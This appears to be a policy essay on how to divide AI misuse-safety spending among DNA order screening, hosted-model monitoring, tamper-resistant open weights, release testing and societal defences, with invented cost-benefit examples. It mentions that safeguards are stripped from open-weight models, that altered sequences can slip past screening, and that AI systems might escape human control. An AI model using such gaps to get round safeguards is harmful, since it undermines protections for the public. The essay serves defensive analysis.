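Someone who wants to build a virus from a digital sequence needs physical DNA, and laboratories usually order it from specialised companies. A company that screens its orders uses software to compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms. It also checks whether the customer is a real laboratory with a good reason to want the DNA. If the software finds a match, a specialist looks at the order and can refuse it. The screening works the same way whether the customer had help from Claude, a model on a laptop or a textbook.

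An attacker needs only one DNA supplier that doesn't screen orders. If nine suppliers in ten screened perfectly, they would stop 90% of attackers who chose a supplier at random, but none who knew which one didn't screen. This is a strong argument for making screening compulsory, and Tse and colleagues list mandatory checks among the measures that make a society more resilient. Machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory create another gap unless the manufacturer builds screening into them. Screening software may also miss a dangerous sequence that someone has altered so that it no longer resembles the original.

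Real attempts to buy dangerous DNA are so rare that a supplier might never see one, which makes it hard to tell how well its screening works. Inspectors can place test orders for harmless DNA that ought to trigger an alarm, but they would need to place many. A supplier that stopped all 20 test orders could still be missing up to 14% of dangerous ones.

Screening also can't stop an attack that requires no made-to-order DNA. Amodei worries about models that could help someone weaponise a virus with widely available materials. If those materials didn't include synthetic DNA, suppliers would have no order to refuse, and the remaining defences would include early detection of outbreaks, protective equipment and faster vaccine production.

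## How should safety effort be divided?

The next dollar or hour of safety work should go where it prevents the most expected harm. The size of a problem matters less than how much the money would reduce it. Suppose misuse of models on private computers does $100 million of harm a year, and $1 million of research would cut that by 1%. Misuse of hosted models does $20 million, and $1 million spent on better classifiers would cut that by a quarter. The classifiers prevent $5 million of harm and the research prevents $1 million. The classifiers should therefore come first, although private computers have less protection and account for more of the harm. (These numbers are invented.)

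The answer can change as people spend money, because the cheapest improvements run out first.

### Three views of where effort should go

Casper and colleagues want a field of research on safeguards that come with every copy of an open-weight model. They consider each method imperfect but think several together could reduce the risk substantially. They also think that companies have little commercial reason to pay for this work and that researchers who do it take a large risk for a limited reward. Casper and colleagues don't claim that this research matters more than other kinds of safety work.

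Companies that sell closed models concentrate on the services they control. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls for stricter vetting and monitoring for access to more capable or permissive models. If the risk rises after launch, OpenAI can block more requests, cut quotas, make users prove their identity again or remove their access. OpenAI accepts that AI with advanced hacking abilities will "almost certainly" spread worldwide. It wants to use what it calls a temporary lead to equip defenders first, and in November it introduced a specialised model, GPT‑6 Cyber, partly for that purpose.

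New abilities seem to appear in closed models first. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with fairly strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The two closed OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI tested them with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the result shows roughly what a customer could do if OpenAI's protections failed.

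*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model. A phishing email, for example, is an ordinary email that asks the reader to click on a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model never sees. To be sure that a model never writes phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing any emails. But an email scanner can check the link, whoever wrote the message.

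Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for material that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse images. They also think that reviewing an account is technically much easier than building safety into a model. A reviewer may have hundreds of requests to examine, and a real attack may reveal what they were for. Their argument therefore supports continued review by providers as well as defences in society.

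Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system around it, and that ruling out either entirely doesn't help. This seems right. The phishing argument is strong when a harmful request looks just like a harmless one. It is weaker for specialised biology, where *Deep Ignorance* showed that a developer can leave much of the relevant knowledge out of a model with little loss for ordinary users.

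*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, also favours defences in society, but bases the argument on the cost of training. The most advanced models cost more to train each year, while the cost of matching any particular ability falls quickly. A government that wants to track the most advanced models can concentrate on a few companies with enormous computing clusters. But if it wants to prevent anyone from obtaining a model with a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, it has to watch more people every year.

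Toner calls the time between an ability's arrival in frontier models and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Society can use that time to prepare, and can get more of it if developers delay wide release or researchers predict the ability earlier. If open-weight models lag frontier models by six months, predicting the ability three months before it arrives and delaying wide release by two months would give defenders 11 months. A hospital that needs 18 months to replace its old equipment would still not be ready in time.

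Toner acknowledges that a buffer may be too short and that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. The argument also covers only misuse by people. Toner is less confident that society could adapt in the same way to AI systems that escape human control.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan say that publicly available AI abilities lag the frontier by a few months at most. They point out that free automated tools have been finding software flaws at superhuman scale for years, and that defenders adopted those tools. But they concede that governments are bad at the kind of work the paper recommends, which requires new laws, funding and cooperation between many agencies. This is a serious weakness in practice, because it's easier to give orders to five AI companies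 than to improve security at every school and hospital.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws in autumn 2026, as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. Emergency response teams were under strain, which Lambert takes as a sign that the system was working. The strain could equally mean that defenders had done too little beforehand.

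Few people in this debate want to put all safety effort into one kind of measure, but how to divide it is still disputed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from the leading developers' industry body, calls societal measures an important complement to technical safeguards. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) likewise presents adaptation as a complement to controls on AI, which become less practical as the number of developers grows. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, calls for stronger safeguards, more resilient societies and shared standards for release.

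### Four ways to spend $10 million

Suppose 1,000 gangs a year use AI to break into companies' payroll systems, and 15% of them use models that nobody monitors. The 15% is the estimated unmonitored share of tokens, but the share among criminals could be very different. Suppose also that each gang that gets help from the best hosted model does $1 million of harm, and that providers stop 80% of the 850 gangs on their services. The other 170 do $170 million of harm.

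Unmonitored models lag behind by L months, and the harm per gang halves with every six months of lag:

h = $1 million × 2^(−L/6).

A lag of six months fits the earlier estimates, which ranged from three to seven months. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. At that lag, the 150 gangs do $500,000 of harm each, or $75 million in total.

A funder has $10 million for one of four options. The effects below are invented, like the other numbers apart from the 15% and the six months:

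- Weights: developers make the best open-weight model resistant to tampering. Half of the 150 gangs would have used that model, and it is no use to them until someone publishes an unprotected copy a month later. This prevents half of the $75 million for a twelfth of the year, or about $3 million.
- Hosted monitoring: providers stop a quarter of the 170 gangs that now get through, which prevents $42.5 million of harm. But a third of those gangs switch to unmonitored models and do about $7 million of harm, so the net gain is about $35 million.
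- Release testing: tests persuade developers to hold back dangerous open-weight models, which lengthens the lag from six months to eight. The harm per unmonitored gang falls to about $397,000, which prevents about $15 million.
- Outside defences: faster patching and better checks on payments cut the harm from every gang by 10%, which prevents about $25 million.

Hosted monitoring comes first, and the spending on weights doesn't even pay for itself. The next table changes the assumptions:

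| Assumptions | Weights | Hosted monitoring | Release testing | Outside defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case: 15% of gangs unmonitored, 6-month lag, tamper resistance lasts 1 month | 3 | **35** | 15 | 25 |
| 50% of gangs unmonitored | 10 | 21 | **52** | 35 |
| Lag of 2 months | 5 | **31** | 25 | 29 |
| No lag | 6 | 28 | 31 | **32** |
| Tamper resistance lasts 12 months | **38** | 35 | 15 | 25 |
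| 50% unmonitored, tamper resistance lasts 6 months | **63** | 21 | 52 | 35 |

The figures are harm prevented in millions of dollars, with the best option in bold.

The ranking depends heavily on the share of gangs that use unmonitored models. Release testing overtakes hosted monitoring once that share reaches about 29%, which is well within the plausible range. A shorter lag has less effect on the ranking. It reduces the value of monitoring by making a switch to an unmonitored model less of a setback for a gang, but outside defences rank first only when the lag drops to about a month.

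In the starting case, tamper resistance ranks first only if it lasts more than 11 months. If half of the gangs use unmonitored models, five months is enough. Current methods probably don't last that long against people who want to remove refusals. Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed have appeared since its release.

The best use of the money also changes as it is spent. If each further $10 million on hosted monitoring stops another quarter of the gangs that still get through, monitoring is the best choice for the first three $10 million rounds, but the fourth does more good in release testing. This is because monitoring has by then driven about 33 more gangs to unmonitored models, and fewer are left on hosted services to stop.

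Other kinds of misuse would give different rankings. People who make abuse images already have open models that are good enough, and many avoid monitored services, so better monitoring of a chatbot would prevent little of that harm. In biology, one successful attack could be catastrophic, and defences such as vaccines take years to prepare. This makes release tests more valuable, as well as filtering dangerous data that an attacker would struggle to replace.

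### Does hosted protection only buy time?

If open-weight models match today's closed ones within months, every misuse that a provider prevents now may soon be possible elsewhere. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude from this that preparing society is the urgent priority.

But a delay can prevent harm permanently if defenders use it. Suppose criminals with a new hacking ability would do $10 million of harm in the first month, and defenders' work reduces the monthly harm by 10% each month. If everyone gets the ability at once, the harm eventually totals $100 million. If a provider keeps it from criminals for six months while defenders work, the first month of misuse does only $5.3 million of harm and the total is $53 million, so the delay prevents $47 million of harm. If defenders do nothing in those six months, the delay only postpones the harm.

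Hosted monitoring and outside defences therefore make each other more valuable, at least when the defences can be built quickly enough. A six-month lag is long enough to repair a lot of software, but in biology it would end long before the defences were ready.

### Could safer weights encourage riskier releases?

A developer that trusts a safeguard might release a model it would otherwise have withheld, and the safeguard might then fail. Suppose a safeguard reduces the harm from a release by 20%, and the developer would have a 60% chance of releasing the model without it. Expected harm stays the same if the safeguard raises that chance to 75%, because 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, and increases if the chance goes any higher.

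Casper and colleagues raise a version of this worry when they warn against "safety washing", work that looks like safety progress but isn't. They think poor tests could reward developers for superficial safeguards. The remedy is for developers to base the decision to release a model on what it can do after a capable attacker has tried to remove its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A weak safeguard then gives them no extra reason to release the model.

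There is little evidence on how developers respond to better safeguards. According to Özcan and colleagues, OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing. Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. Developers like these may release models whether or not better safeguards exist, in which case even a modest safeguard is an improvement if they adopt it.

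### What is known about present effort

There seems to be no public breakdown of spending on the four options. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* groups the company's goals, not its spending, under security, safeguards, alignment and policy. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* names 15 people who work on classifiers and other safeguards around a model, but it introduces them as "some names", so this isn't a count of the field.

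The best available evidence is what developers write about their own models. Of the ten reports on popular open-weight models that Casper and colleagues examined, six mentioned curating training data for safety, some in only a few sentences. None mentioned tamper-resistant training or staged release. Among the image and video generators commonly used for deepfakes, only FLUX and Wan had reports that mentioned safety-focused data curation. Developers may do more than they report, but the reports suggest that safeguards designed to survive release get little attention from the companies best placed to build them.

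### What each organisation can do

A closed-model developer controls its accounts, its classifiers and the security of its weights. In the starting case, its next $10 million should go to hosted monitoring. Anthropic left contractor accounts without working classifiers, which suggests that checking coverage may be a better use of the money than slightly improving a good classifier. The same budget should also cover protecting the weights from theft. The developer can also help defenders outside its own service. OpenAI plans to reach small hospitals and water utilities through the security companies that serve them. It also wants AI laboratories to share signs of abuse, which would make it harder for a gang that loses its account at one company to open one at another.

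An open-weight developer has to do most of its safety work before release. For biology, it can filter out a whole field of dangerous data and publish what it removed, so that others can learn why some filters work better. For hacking, where filtering would probably damage the model's ordinary programming ability, it should spend more on testing modified versions of the model and on warning software companies about what the model can do. It should also decide in advance which result would stop the release.

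An outside provider can screen the requests it handles. Narayanan and Kapoor propose that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. By the earlier best guesses, outside providers process about 42 trillion of the 94 trillion unmonitored tokens a day. If they screened all of it, the unmonitored share would fall from 15% to 8%. Harm would fall by less than that, because some criminals would move to their own servers. Still, few other measures could cover so much use with existing technology.

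A government can pay for outside defences, which are never the worst option in the example. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest helping schools, hospitals and power companies to test their own systems with AI, and paying people who find flaws in them. Governments can also require release testing. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that the largest developers should test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to an agency with the authority to act. The proposal covers only the most capable models, so it would do little about older ones that are already good enough for fraud.

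Governments can try to lengthen the capability lag too. In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei called for keeping powerful chips out of China and cracking down on large-scale distillation. In the starting case, a lag of 12 months instead of six would prevent $37.5 million of harm from unmonitored models. Toner thinks chip controls can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement but could limit how many organisations can build the largest clusters.

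A research funder should look for work that companies have little reason to pay for, such as tamper resistance. Tamper resistance ranks low in the starting case because it lasts only a month, but a method that lasted a year would change the ranking. A funder can reasonably support several such projects, even if each is unlikely to succeed, provided that independent teams then try to break the resulting methods.

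Measuring the share of gangs that use unmonitored models may be an even better investment. Suppose a funder thinks the share is equally likely to be 15% or 50%. Without knowing which, its best choice is release testing, which prevents an average of about $33.5 million. If it knew the share, it could choose hosted monitoring at 15% and release testing at 50%, and prevent an average of about $43.5 million. A study that settled the question would therefore be worth up to $10 million for a single $10 million spending decision, and other funders could use the answer too.
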